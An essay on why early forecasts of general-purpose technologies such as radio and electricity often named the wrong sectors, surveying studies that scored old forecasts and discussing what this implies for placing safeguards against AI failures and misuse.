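# Why early forecasts of a new technology's uses often pick the wrong sectors, and what this means for AI's first failures and misuse

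## General-purpose technologies and four ways to be wrong about their uses

Companies, investors and governments have long tried to forecast how people will use a new technology. Many of the best-known forecasts failed because the technology worked and spread, but had its large effects in a sector the forecasters had not named. Radio is the usual example. Guglielmo Marconi, who developed practical wireless telegraphy in the 1890s, expected it to carry private messages between points that no wire could join. Its major use turned out to be broadcasting, in which one station transmits to everyone who owns a receiver. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), notes that Marconi expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies, and that this was the reverse of the market that developed.

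*Marconi's Plans for the World*, a magazine interview by Ivan Narodny (1912), gives some of the arithmetic behind Marconi's view. An Atlantic cable cost four million dollars and needed constant repair, while a pair of wireless stations cost under 150,000 dollars, so a word that cost 25 cents by cable might cost two or three cents by wireless. Marconi also saw that anyone with a receiving station might pick up the waves. He regarded this as theft and thought he could prevent it by tuning each transmitter to a matching receiver, but broadcasting later became a business by sending signals for anyone with a receiver to pick up.

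Marconi was right about radio's first important market, but wrong about its most important one, which was broadcasting. The Museum of the History of Science in Oxford describes early success at sea and in the armed forces, and Marconi set up a subsidiary for the maritime market in 1900. According to the museum's *The early life of Guglielmo Marconi 1874-1895*, the Royal Navy and the merchant navy took up wireless in 1899, and many merchant ships were carrying rented Marconi sets by 1903. The broadcasting boom came much later. TV Technology's *'Inventing American Broadcasting'* dates it from 2 November 1920, when the manufacturer Westinghouse broadcast election results from Pittsburgh to help sell receivers.

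Here, a technology's first real impact means the earliest use large enough to show in data on adoption, cost, output or harm. Demonstrations and trials do not count. The three faint clicks Marconi heard from across the Atlantic in December 1901 were a demonstration, while the radio sets rented to merchant ships were an impact because historians can count them.

Adoption and productivity do not always rise together. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares electricity and information technology in the United States by adoption, falling relative prices and productivity growth. Both technologies spread widely and improved as they spread, yet productivity growth slowed at the start of each era. Someone relying on output figures would therefore have dated the first impact of either one far too late. Figures on harm, such as accident counts, insurance claims and court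 cases, have a different weakness because they depend on someone recording the harm.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Electricity and information technology are what economists call general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that improves over a long period, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. (A sector is a branch of activity, such as retail, medicine or software, in which people use a technology.) The three traits come from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper that appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. They call the last trait "innovational complementarities". When the core technology improves, research in the sectors that use it becomes more productive, and inventions in those sectors make it more worthwhile to improve the core again.

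Bresnahan and Trajtenberg see a single generic function behind a general-purpose technology's many uses. Steam engines and electric motors supply continuous rotary motion, and electronic circuits supply binary logic. The uses are hard to predict because they often look nothing like the function. Sewing and polishing by hand were not obvious candidates for rotary motion, and few people would have thought of carburetion, the mixing of fuel and air in a car engine, as a kind of computing. Logic circuits often need a very large number of steps to do the work of mechanical parts, so replacing those parts makes sense only once the circuits are almost free. A kilobit of memory cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent by about 1990. A forecaster would have had to expect that drop in price to predict computers in car engines.

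A forecast that overlooks a sector may also help to delay the technology's use there. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the makers of a core technology decide how much to invest in it partly by guessing what its users will invent, while the users decide by guessing how good the technology will become. Neither side collects the full gain from its own work, so both invest too little and too late, and poor foresight about the other side can slow both down further.

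Economists disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey review the dispute in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Some scholars include only steam, electricity and, less confidently, computing. Bekar and colleagues also include the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship. The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is very useful. He observes that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen is "general-purpose" and has had hardly any. Bekar and colleagues reply that a general-purpose technology must also have no close substitutes, a condition that electricity meets but the pen does not.

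Patent data have not settled the matter either. Moser and Nicholas (2004) scored electricity patents by how widely later patents cited them. Such indexes take one minus the sum of the squared shares of citations from each technical field, so a patent scores zero if all its citations come from one field and close to one if they are spread across many. Electricity patents scored lower than Moser and Nicholas expected of a general-purpose technology, and they concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. But Bekar and colleagues point out that inventors of radios and household machines did not as a rule cite electricity as a condition of their inventions. The index is probably a bad measure of generality, since electricity does poorly on it.

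3D printing, in which a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital model, is a doubtful case. Choi, a public-policy researcher at Seoul National University, found 3D printing inventions in a variety of industries and argued that the technology can count as general-purpose. But the patents were somewhat concentrated. Among firms that patented as users of 3D printing, five medical device firms, well under one per cent of the group, produced about nine per cent of the patents. Patents also show where firms invent, which can differ a good deal from where they produce. Moulding and machining can make many of the same parts, so 3D printing looks weak on the condition about substitutes.

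Bekar and colleagues argue against reserving the label for technologies that transformed the economy, although that would be simpler and some economists do it. Their example is the laser. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, and lasers made possible things that nothing else could do, yet they fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. People studying forecasts have another reason to keep the size of the effects out of the definition. If a technology joins the list only after it has changed the world in ways that people remember, the list will be full of surprises because of how it was selected.

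### Four errors

Forecasters can be wrong about the uses of a general-purpose technology in four ways. They can pick the wrong sector, get the sector right but the date wrong, get the sector right but the technical route wrong, or foresee the use but miss the harm that comes with it.

The American pioneers of the video recorder, RCA and Ampex, picked the wrong sector. They at first thought of it as equipment for television stations, and gave up before they had a truly usable product. The mass market was in homes, and the Japanese firms Matsushita and Sony won it. Rosenberg, who tells this story, notes that some of the American developers had seen the home market too. But the Japanese firms were confident, from their own manufacturing experience, that they could bring the cost down and the recording capacity up. The mistake was therefore at least partly about cost, and less about imagination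 than it first appears.

Rosenberg's example of a forecast that got the timing wrong is the aircraft gas turbine. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged it impractical because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with little more than one pound for the piston engines of the day. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee had considered the right application and the right measure, but its figure was nearly forty times too high. Forecasters can also expect uses too soon. Marconi told Narodny that within two generations wireless would supply power, heat and light, and even fertilize fields, but more than a century later homes and factories still get their electricity through wires.

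Communication satellites show how a forecaster can be right about which sector will grow and wrong about which technology will serve it. Satellites once had excellent prospects as carriers of long-distance calls, and call traffic did grow, but undersea cables carried much of the growth. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic cable, which opened in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s nearly 1.5 million. Someone who correctly predicted huge growth in international telephone traffic could still have lost money on satellites. Fibre-optic cables depended on lasers, which Bell Laboratories' patent lawyers had at first refused to patent because light waves had never mattered to the telephone business.

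Marconi is also an example of someone who missed a harm. He was right about radio's use and its customers, but badly wrong about what would follow. His customers included navies, and in the 1912 interview he conceded that some of the waves might serve military purposes. In the same interview he said that the coming wireless era would make war impossible, "because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began two years later, and according to Gunston's *Marconi Father of Radio* (1965), it was the first war in which radio served as a tactical weapon. Marconi was talking loosely about a future in which power as well as messages would travel through the air, so his remark should not be judged as a careful prediction.

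How accurate forecasters look depends a good deal on which of these errors count as misses. The 1940 committee got the date wrong but did rather better at choosing which machine to study, and for what job.

### Rosenberg's thesis and its evidence

Rosenberg argues that the uses of a new technology stay hard to foresee even after it has been shown to work. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, by contrast, thought that the first successful innovation settled the large questions and left an easy path for imitators. Rosenberg holds that a new set of questions, mostly economic, opens at that point. Beta-blockers, for instance, were introduced to treat two heart conditions. Doctors now prescribe them for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism, largely because they found new uses after they had begun prescribing the drugs.

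He gives five reasons for the uncertainty. New technologies arrive in a crude state, and they depend on complementary inventions that may not exist yet. It is hard to picture a whole new system instead of an addition to the old one. Inventors set out to solve narrow problems. Finally, someone has to find a human want that the technology can meet at an acceptable price. He suggests that "ignorance" may be a better word than "uncertainty", since the people making the decisions cannot assign even rough probabilities to the outcomes.

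Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", but says he deliberately chose the anecdotes to include many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. The economist Luc Soete, whose comments appear alongside the paper, suspected that historians take an interest in the technologies whose effects surprised people, and he asked for a fuller account of what should count as a major technology. His worry is a form of hindsight selection, the bias of counting only the forecasts people remember, usually the embarrassing ones. Soete also doubted that all fields are equally unpredictable, since drug research proceeds largely by trial and error, while chip designers were following a fairly straight path of miniaturization.

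Both objections seem sound and have some support elsewhere. Bekar and colleagues think the breadth of biotechnology and nanotechnology was clear early, although computers and the internet came as a surprise. Rosenberg's own stories also include people who foresaw how a technology would be used. David Sarnoff, who later led RCA, imagined radio bringing news and music into every household while others in the industry struggled to think of any use for public broadcasting beyond Sunday sermons.

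Somebody often does foresee the use, but it is hard to pick that person out in advance. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also commented on the paper, points out that people in the mid-twentieth century did not lack imagination. They expected routine space travel and feared governments with total technological control over their citizens, but they mostly missed decentralized computing and communication. Mokyr adds resistance from regulators, litigants and neighbours as a source of uncertainty that Rosenberg leaves out. He thinks forecasters can still rule some things out, even when they cannot say what will happen.

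The anecdotes show that well-placed and well-informed people have repeatedly failed to see the main use of a technology that already worked, but not how often this happens, because nobody collected the unremarkable correct forecasts with the same care.

### Why the errors matter for AI

Forecasts of AI's uses matter in practice because people put safety effort where they expect harm. Safeguards, the human or technical checks that stop an error or abuse before it does damage, take money and attention, so regulators, companies and researchers cannot put them everywhere. They have to guess where AI will fail, meaning cause harm that nobody intends, and where people will misuse it, meaning use it to cause harm on purpose.

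Each error would misdirect precautions in a different way. If forecasters name the wrong sector, hospitals might get the rules while the accidents happen in a less closely watched business. If they get only the date wrong, safeguards may come too late, or come early and lapse after some quiet years that make them look like a waste of money. If they get the route wrong, inspectors check the kind of system they expected while the damage comes through another kind. Missing a harm could be the hardest error to deal with, since people in a sector may welcome a use that everyone foresaw and have no safeguard against the harm it brings.

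All of this assumes that harm is concentrated where use is, which is far from certain. A very profitable use may do little damage, and a minor one may do a lot if nobody checks the results.

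## How often technology forecasts have been right

Researchers have collected old forecasts in bulk and checked each one against what happened, because stories such as Marconi's cannot show how often forecasters name the wrong use for a technology. The hit rates they found for individual forecasters range from 3 to 100 per cent. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose and scored the forecasts. None of them directly scored whether the forecaster had named the right sector.

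### Technologies and their effects

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects against the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject did not help at all. People who expected things to stay as they were did about as well as people who expected change. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

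Marconi's forecast that wireless would carry power was about a technology, and his forecast that it would make war impossible was about an effect, meaning any consequence of a technology. A forecaster can get an effect wrong by naming the wrong sector or by misjudging war, wages or family life. Wise's result therefore supports the idea that uses are harder to foresee than machines, but it doesn't separate errors about sectors from other errors about effects.

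In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, counted about 45 per cent of these forecasts as accurate. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the scoring. Eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities marked each forecast as 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or better.

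Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, and accuracy differed widely between them. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other group did better than about 50 per cent. The Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists the other eight as infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. Albright's explanation is that computing and communications were already visibly improving and getting cheaper at a steady pace in 1967. Falling costs also sustain themselves for a while, because cheaper equipment lets more people experiment, and their inventions advance the technology.

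Two of the judges' top four forecasts were the "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers. Both were right, and both specified a user as well as a machine. The other two were easier to get right than they look. One was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", which could be right whether satellites or undersea cables prevailed. The other was that lasers would have many applications, including sensing, measuring, communication, cutting and welding, with no indication of which would matter most. The judges ranked human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining last.

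Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive by 2000, although they said elsewhere that the book was not an attempt to predict. He points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" developments, to which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is about 83 per cent, so they must have given the main list higher odds than that.

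Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy in a different set of forecasts. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian US Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four rating each one. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection, which agrees with Albright's finding about computers and communication.

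Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if any developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even as an experiment. They chose this rule because whether an army uses a weapon depends on politics as well as engineering. A forecast could therefore count as entirely true even if nobody had found a use for the weapon. They also left out false negatives, meaning technologies that appeared without anyone on their list having predicted them, and they regard this omission as a serious limitation.

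Forecasters score best in computing, which seems to conflict with the case histories, where computing is the standard example of a technology whose uses surprised people. Both can be true if the scored forecasts were mostly about whether a capability would exist. A forecaster in 1967 could see that computers would get cheaper and spread through business without foreseeing that ordinary people would want one at home.

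Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, was much stricter about dates. Mullins could check 435 forecasts from 16 documents by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome, all forecasting at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a success only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 152 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded. The rate for technology forecasts was similar, at 37 per cent.

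Many of the failed forecasts were wrong only about timing. After Mullins set aside 12 extreme cases, 236 of the remaining 423 events had happened at some date, so about one forecast in five was right about the event but wrong about the year. The forecast dates were too early about as often as they were too late. Forecasts for ten years ahead did no better than forecasts for more than twenty. By contrast, an earlier study by the same research group, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were right, but only 14 per cent of those for longer periods.

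Mullins also found that forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for forecasts that relied on expert opinion. The gap is probably real but hard to interpret, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Some of that report's wording was so loose that it seemed to describe things that already existed. For example, it predicted a light rocket weapon for infantry by 1984, although the bazooka had entered service in 1942.

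An advantage of trend forecasts is that researchers can test the method on many technologies and learn how large its errors usually are. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) does this for costs. It assumes that the costs of all technologies follow the same kind of random path, each with its own average rate of decline and volatility, and uses this to estimate the likely range of future solar panel prices. Such a forecast can help predict when a use will begin, by estimating roughly when a device will cost less than its rival, but it doesn't identify who will want the device at that price.

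### Why the scores disagree

Three assessments of the forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's book reached different results. Albright's judges rated about 45 per cent of the 100 forecasts on the list as correct. The futurist Andy Hines reviewed the same 100 and found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close. Counting those near misses as correct would raise his figure to 74 per cent. Mullins applied the rule about dates to 32 forecasts from the book and counted 12, or 38 per cent, as correct.

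Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored their novels and stories. It gave each prediction 2 points if unambiguously right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong, and also rated its difficulty. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

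Karnofsky called the record "fine", meaning that the writers had done about as well as a thoughtful person would at most things. Asimov's correct predictions impressed him because they were detailed and far from obvious. He admitted that he had no numerical benchmark for "fine". He also had a stake in the answer, since he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a critic could dismiss that argument if long-range forecasting were hopeless.

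The blogger Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged them far more harshly. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent, and found several others too vague to mark. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12, which were off by a year or two, as "essentially correct". Luu marked Kurzweil on the Wikipedia list that one of these admirers had cited.

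Luu judges predictions by their literal wording, including the date, so he counts one that came true two years late as false. He doesn't score predictions hedged with "may", since nothing could prove them wrong. Kott and Perconti instead rewrote "possible if research succeeds" as an unconditional statement before scoring it. The reviews also differ in whose predictions they assess. Karnofsky picked writers famous for entertaining readers, while a list of well-known futurists probably favours people who became famous by making bold claims.

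The same marks can produce different scores depending on how they are combined. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had volunteers mark 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Luu points out that only three had an average mark that rounds to "true". If a prediction passes whenever "true" was its most common mark, 14 pass. People can also judge the same forecast differently. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, then changed it to "ambiguous" after an objection from a reader, who thought it was a plain miss.

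The forecasters Luu rated well knew their subject deeply. He gives Steve Yegge, an engineer with inside knowledge of Amazon and Google, 50 per cent, and he thinks Microsoft's early leaders were uncannily good at judging which technologies would matter. Judging that is closer to naming the right sector than most of what other researchers have scored, and these forecasters' success conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise hardly helps. But Luu chose these people because he remembered them doing well, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, largely by betting against rash predictions.

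Some researchers now use language models to score forecasts. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, and Jonny Spicer, of the organization Sage, tried to automate part of it. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI models an article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The models found 10 of them and gave 7 of the 10 the same score as Arb. One model found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. Its scores were also harsher than Arb's at first, and Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer, so the agreement is partly a result of this tuning. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) called the results promising and asked readers whom to score next.

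Using language models as forecasters adds a worse problem, which is that they already know the history they are tested on. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents ran simulated firms through fifty years of technological change and a model judged their foresight. In every historical period scored, the agents saw the coming shift but did not commit their firms to it. Their prior knowledge makes this weak evidence about sectors. The paper warns that scores rose with hindsight, that the judge had hindsight too, and that the experiment covers only four runs with two models.

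### Hindsight selection

The forecasts people retell are a biased sample, and the bias can be very large. Suppose forecasters get 400 of every 1,000 predictions right, and writers later retell one miss in ten, because misses are funny, but only one hit in a hundred. Readers would then see 60 misses and 4 hits, and would conclude that forecasters are wrong about 94 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. This can happen even if every story is true, and more stories chosen the same way will not correct it.

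According to the introduction to a collection of failed predictions in Quartz, experts are usually right about the direction of change but wrong about the pace, the main uses and the social consequences. The collection mentions the telephone, which people once expected to bring music and lectures to subscribers. Marconi made the opposite mistake about radio. The general rule may be true, but a list of predictions chosen for being wrong cannot show how often experts miss the main use.

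Selective examples can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports Paul Crabtree's assessment that about 80 per cent of the dozens of predictions in a 1901 book by the novelist H. G. Wells were at least partly right. The figure is high in part because it includes partly correct predictions and because the assessment covers Wells, whom people remember as a prophet. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes both sides of the debate for using selective examples. Believers in long-range forecasting list a few prescient forecasts, and doubters list a few that failed badly.

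Kahn and Wiener's list, the sixteen documents and Arb's search of old essays are better samples because the researchers took whatever forecasts they found. But the researchers still had to choose which books and writers to search, and all three samples are missing forecasts that nobody printed or kept.

### The missing baseline

A hit rate means little unless we know what an uninformed guesser would have scored. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a forecaster who predicts that world population will exceed five billion in ten years, and who will be right without showing any skill. In some of psychologist Philip Tetlock's political forecasting tournaments, every question had a fixed set of possible answers, so he could calculate how a random guesser, or "dart-throwing chimp", would score. This calculation is seldom possible for old technology forecasts.

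Kott and Perconti review a small study of predictions about mental health care. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine developments would occur and that nine others would not, and by 2011 they had been right about 13 of the 18. Guessing by coin toss would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty, so the record is respectable but could still be luck.

Mullins tried to estimate how often guessing would succeed for the larger collection. If events fall at random within a 59-year span, a random date will land inside the permitted window about 21 per cent of the time. Forecasts from measured trends did far better than that, but expert forecasts scored 17 per cent. Mullins concluded that every method beats guessing, but this does not follow for the experts, because the test could show only that a method was worse than chance, not that it was better. Open Philanthropy,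 which commissioned the study, did not find the baseline convincing. The baseline also covers only dates, so it does not measure how often a guesser would name the right sector.

If a technology might have its first real impact in any of 20 sectors, all equally likely, a forecaster who names one at random will be right 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who is right 25 per cent of the time does five times better than chance but is still wrong in three cases out of four. The score also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the economy, since a broad sector such as "business" is easier to predict correctly than a narrow one such as "airline reservations". By contrast, a forecast that a certain machine will exist by 2000 has only two possible outcomes. This difference in the number of possible outcomes may explain part of the gap that Wise found between forecasts of technologies and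 forecasts of their effects.

The same arithmetic explains why someone so often turns out to have foreseen the use. If 20 people each name one of the 20 sectors at random, the chance that at least one of them is right is about 64 per cent. Historians can therefore find someone like David Sarnoff for most technologies, whether or not that person knew something the others did not. Real sectors are not equally likely, so a better baseline would be a simple rule, such as naming the sector that spent most on the previous technology. A forecaster who repeatedly beat that rule would have shown skill at choosing sectors. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

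Wise's finding is most of the measured evidence on this error, and it covers effects of every kind over fifty years in one country. The stronger claim, that early forecasters usually pick the wrong sector, rests on case histories, many of which people remember because the outcome was surprising. The claim may well be true, if only because there are so many sectors to choose from. In that case, a wrong pick alone is weak evidence of poor judgment, and the forecaster's reasons are more useful to study than the fact that the forecast failed.

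## Gains that wait for other changes: electricity in factories

Electricity is a good case for studying forecasters' reasons as well as their results, because inventors, engineers and politicians published their expectations for about fifty years while factories and homes were adopting it. Nearly all of them correctly expected it to matter a great deal, but they disagreed about where. The largest gain that economists have measured came in American factories in the 1920s, about forty years after the first factory motor, but the most widely read forecasters wrote mostly about other uses.

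### What forecasters expected

In July 1892 the American inventor Elihu Thomson, in *Future Electrical Development*, foresaw electric trains, cheap aluminium and electric gardening. He also thought ships might soon signal without wires through a mile or so of fog. The wireless forecast was good, since ships became radio's first important customers. The aluminium forecast was right but easy, because manufacturers had been extracting the metal with electricity for several years. Electric gardening has stayed a small use.

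Thomson's forecast about trains is harder to judge. In a newspaper item of the period, *Electricity Taking the Place of Steam*, he said he meant the large railways between cities and expected the change in the near future. He argued that electric locomotives would be faster because a motor simply turns, while a steam engine has parts that must stop and reverse at every stroke. Thomas Edison made the same argument that year, and *Edison's Electric Railway*, in the Thames Advertiser, quotes him as seeing no reason why a train should not reach 200 miles an hour. Electric trains in France and Japan now run at nearly that speed, so both men were right about the engineering. But that took about a century, and most American main lines went from steam to diesel.

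Trade editors did better on this point. The Baltimore Sun's *Electricity in 1900* (1894) gives the views of four. The editor of the *Electrical World* thought electric trains improbable on long trunk lines but certain to take over city streets. He also expected electric light to replace every other kind in towns, and motors to enter gradually into all work that needed power. Most of this came true within about thirty years. The other three wrote largely about the home, and one expected people of moderate means to be cooking with electricity by 1900. Only about 3 per cent of American homes had even electric light by then, according to the economic historian Paul David's figures, reported in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

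Some of these forecasts were partly advertising. *Electrical futures past* (Gooday, 2005) describes an 1890 article in which Arthur Kennelly, Edison's senior electrician, promised electric burglar alarms, carpet sweepers and coffee heaters. Edison's company needed customers who would buy current for more than lighting. Gooday thinks such writing persuaded householders to invest in electricity and so helped the forecasts come true. That is plausible, though he gives no figures for the effect.

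The same writer could make both good and absurd predictions in one article. In 1892 the chemist William Crookes predicted wireless telegraphy, but he also suggested that electricians might control the weather and kill the insects and fungi that attack crops. Two years later Houston, in *Electric Invention of the Future*, said he could dimly foresee a machine that would record unspoken thought. Someone collecting old forecasts could make Crookes look prescient or foolish by choosing which passage to quote.

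Edison's best-known forecast about electricity concerns medicine. Click Americana's *Thomas Edison says electricity will cure everything* (1914) reprints an interview whose headline promises a cure for all the world's ills. Edison himself was more careful, saying that medicine would be the future use that benefited people most but that its possibilities were "practically unknown". He added that researchers had to work in secret because quacks seized on every announcement. He also expected engineers to generate electricity directly from coal, without boilers, perhaps as soon as "tomorrow", but coal-fired power stations still use boilers. Medicine did come to rely on electricity, in X-ray machines and pacemakers for example, so that forecast was reasonable. But he did not mention American factories, which were then halfway through a switch to electric power that would soon show up in the national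 output figures.

By the 1920s the forecasts were about social change. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told the state's General Assembly in 1925 that electric power would reverse the concentration of industry and the growth of slum cities. Henry Ford wanted to break up cities and base American life on villages, each with its own small factory. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934) the critic Lewis Mumford expected small automated plants in pleasant places, and manufacturing even in farmhouses. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, many liberal and progressive reformers of the time shared these hopes.

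They reasoned that steam had made the industrial city, because a steam engine has to stand next to the machines it drives, so machines and workers had crowded around it. Electricity travels by wire, so the machines and workers could now spread out. Ford tried this, although he preferred a dam at each village to long power lines. By the mid-1920s he had opened small water-powered factories near Detroit, and four of them employed about 540 people between them. They made screws, valves and other parts for assembly at his giant plants. Ford said the villages were cheaper to run, but they would probably have shown a loss if he had counted his unused property and unfinished projects.

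Pinchot was right that electricity would enter the daily life of "every man, woman and child in America", but wrong about its effect on cities, because it also powered lifts, subways and office lighting, which let more people live and work in the centre. The magazine's explanation is that those with money in cities and large factories adapted the technology to their own ends. Many Americans later left crowded cities, but they mostly went to suburbs, by car, rather than to villages with workshops.

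Mumford noticed the most important technical fact, that machines no longer had to stand in groups around a belt because each could have its own motor. He concluded that factories would get smaller and scatter, but manufacturers used the same freedom to rearrange the inside of the factory.

### What came first

Lighting came first, with Edison selling current for it from 1882. Electric light cost far more than gas, so its earliest customers were in the financial districts of New York and London. Streetcars followed after Frank Sprague designed the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. He electrified the streetcars of Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, and within about fifteen years nearly all American streetcar lines were electric. The electrochemical industry grew up around cheap water power, and an aluminium company was among the first large customers at Niagara Falls in 1895.

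Factories adopted electricity more slowly. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first use of an electric motor to drive factory machinery to about 1883. In 1899 motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machines in American manufacturing. The share reached 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. Lighting companies had encouraged the first motors because their generators were busy at night and idle by day.

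Printers were the first to adopt electric motors, and in 1889 printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all the motor capacity in American manufacturing. Clothing and textile makers were also early, since they too needed cleanliness, steady speed and easy control. The order of industries then changed little. Jovanovic and Rousseau ranked fifteen manufacturing industries by the electric share of their power in different years. The 1899 ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the 1909 ranking and 0.72 with the 1929 ranking, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A forecaster in 1899 could therefore have identified the later leaders within manufacturing fairly well by naming the industries that already relied most on electricity, but this method would not have predicted how much manufacturing as a whole would gain.

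The date of electricity's first real impact depends on the measure. It is the 1880s by lighting sales or deaths from overhead wires, around 1909 by factory power, and after the First World War by output, when manufacturing finally outpaced the rest of the economy. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, use total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, or 76 per cent over the decade. Over the same decade, it grew by 41 per cent in mining and about 22 per cent in the private economy as a whole.

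Farming came last, at 14 per cent, although farm electrification had plenty of advocates. The radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity describes a 1926 book whose author urged farmers to electrify but was vague about the uses, mentioning grindstones, milking machines and the farmhouse. Private power companies found rural lines relatively unprofitable and left them until later.

### From one shaft to many motors

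The way factories used steam power helps explain the delay. In a steam-driven factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that ran along the ceiling for the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts and belts turned from morning until night, however few machines were working, and friction in them could absorb between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine failed, the whole factory stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the work called for a different order.

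At first, manufacturers replaced only the engine. In a Connecticut textile mill that an engineer visited in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts and pulleys. Power could now come from a distant river, but nothing inside the mill had changed.

The next arrangement was group drive, in which one motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The General Electric works at Schenectady was probably the first large example, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in total. A manager could now stop one department and keep the others running. Builders could put departments in separate wings, and a breakdown stopped one shop instead of the whole factory. Firms typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of their coal. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the total cost of making a product, so even the largest of these savings came to less than 1 per cent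 of costs, too little to justify rebuilding a factory.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. That made it look wasteful, and most engineers of the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines. But it let factories arrange machines in the order the product needed them. With the belts gone, cranes could travel overhead, light reached the benches, and the air no longer carried greasy dust. Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901, found that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. His figures probably overstate the average, because they came from firms that had chosen to convert and were pleased with the result. Still,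 a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than all the coal that group drive saved.

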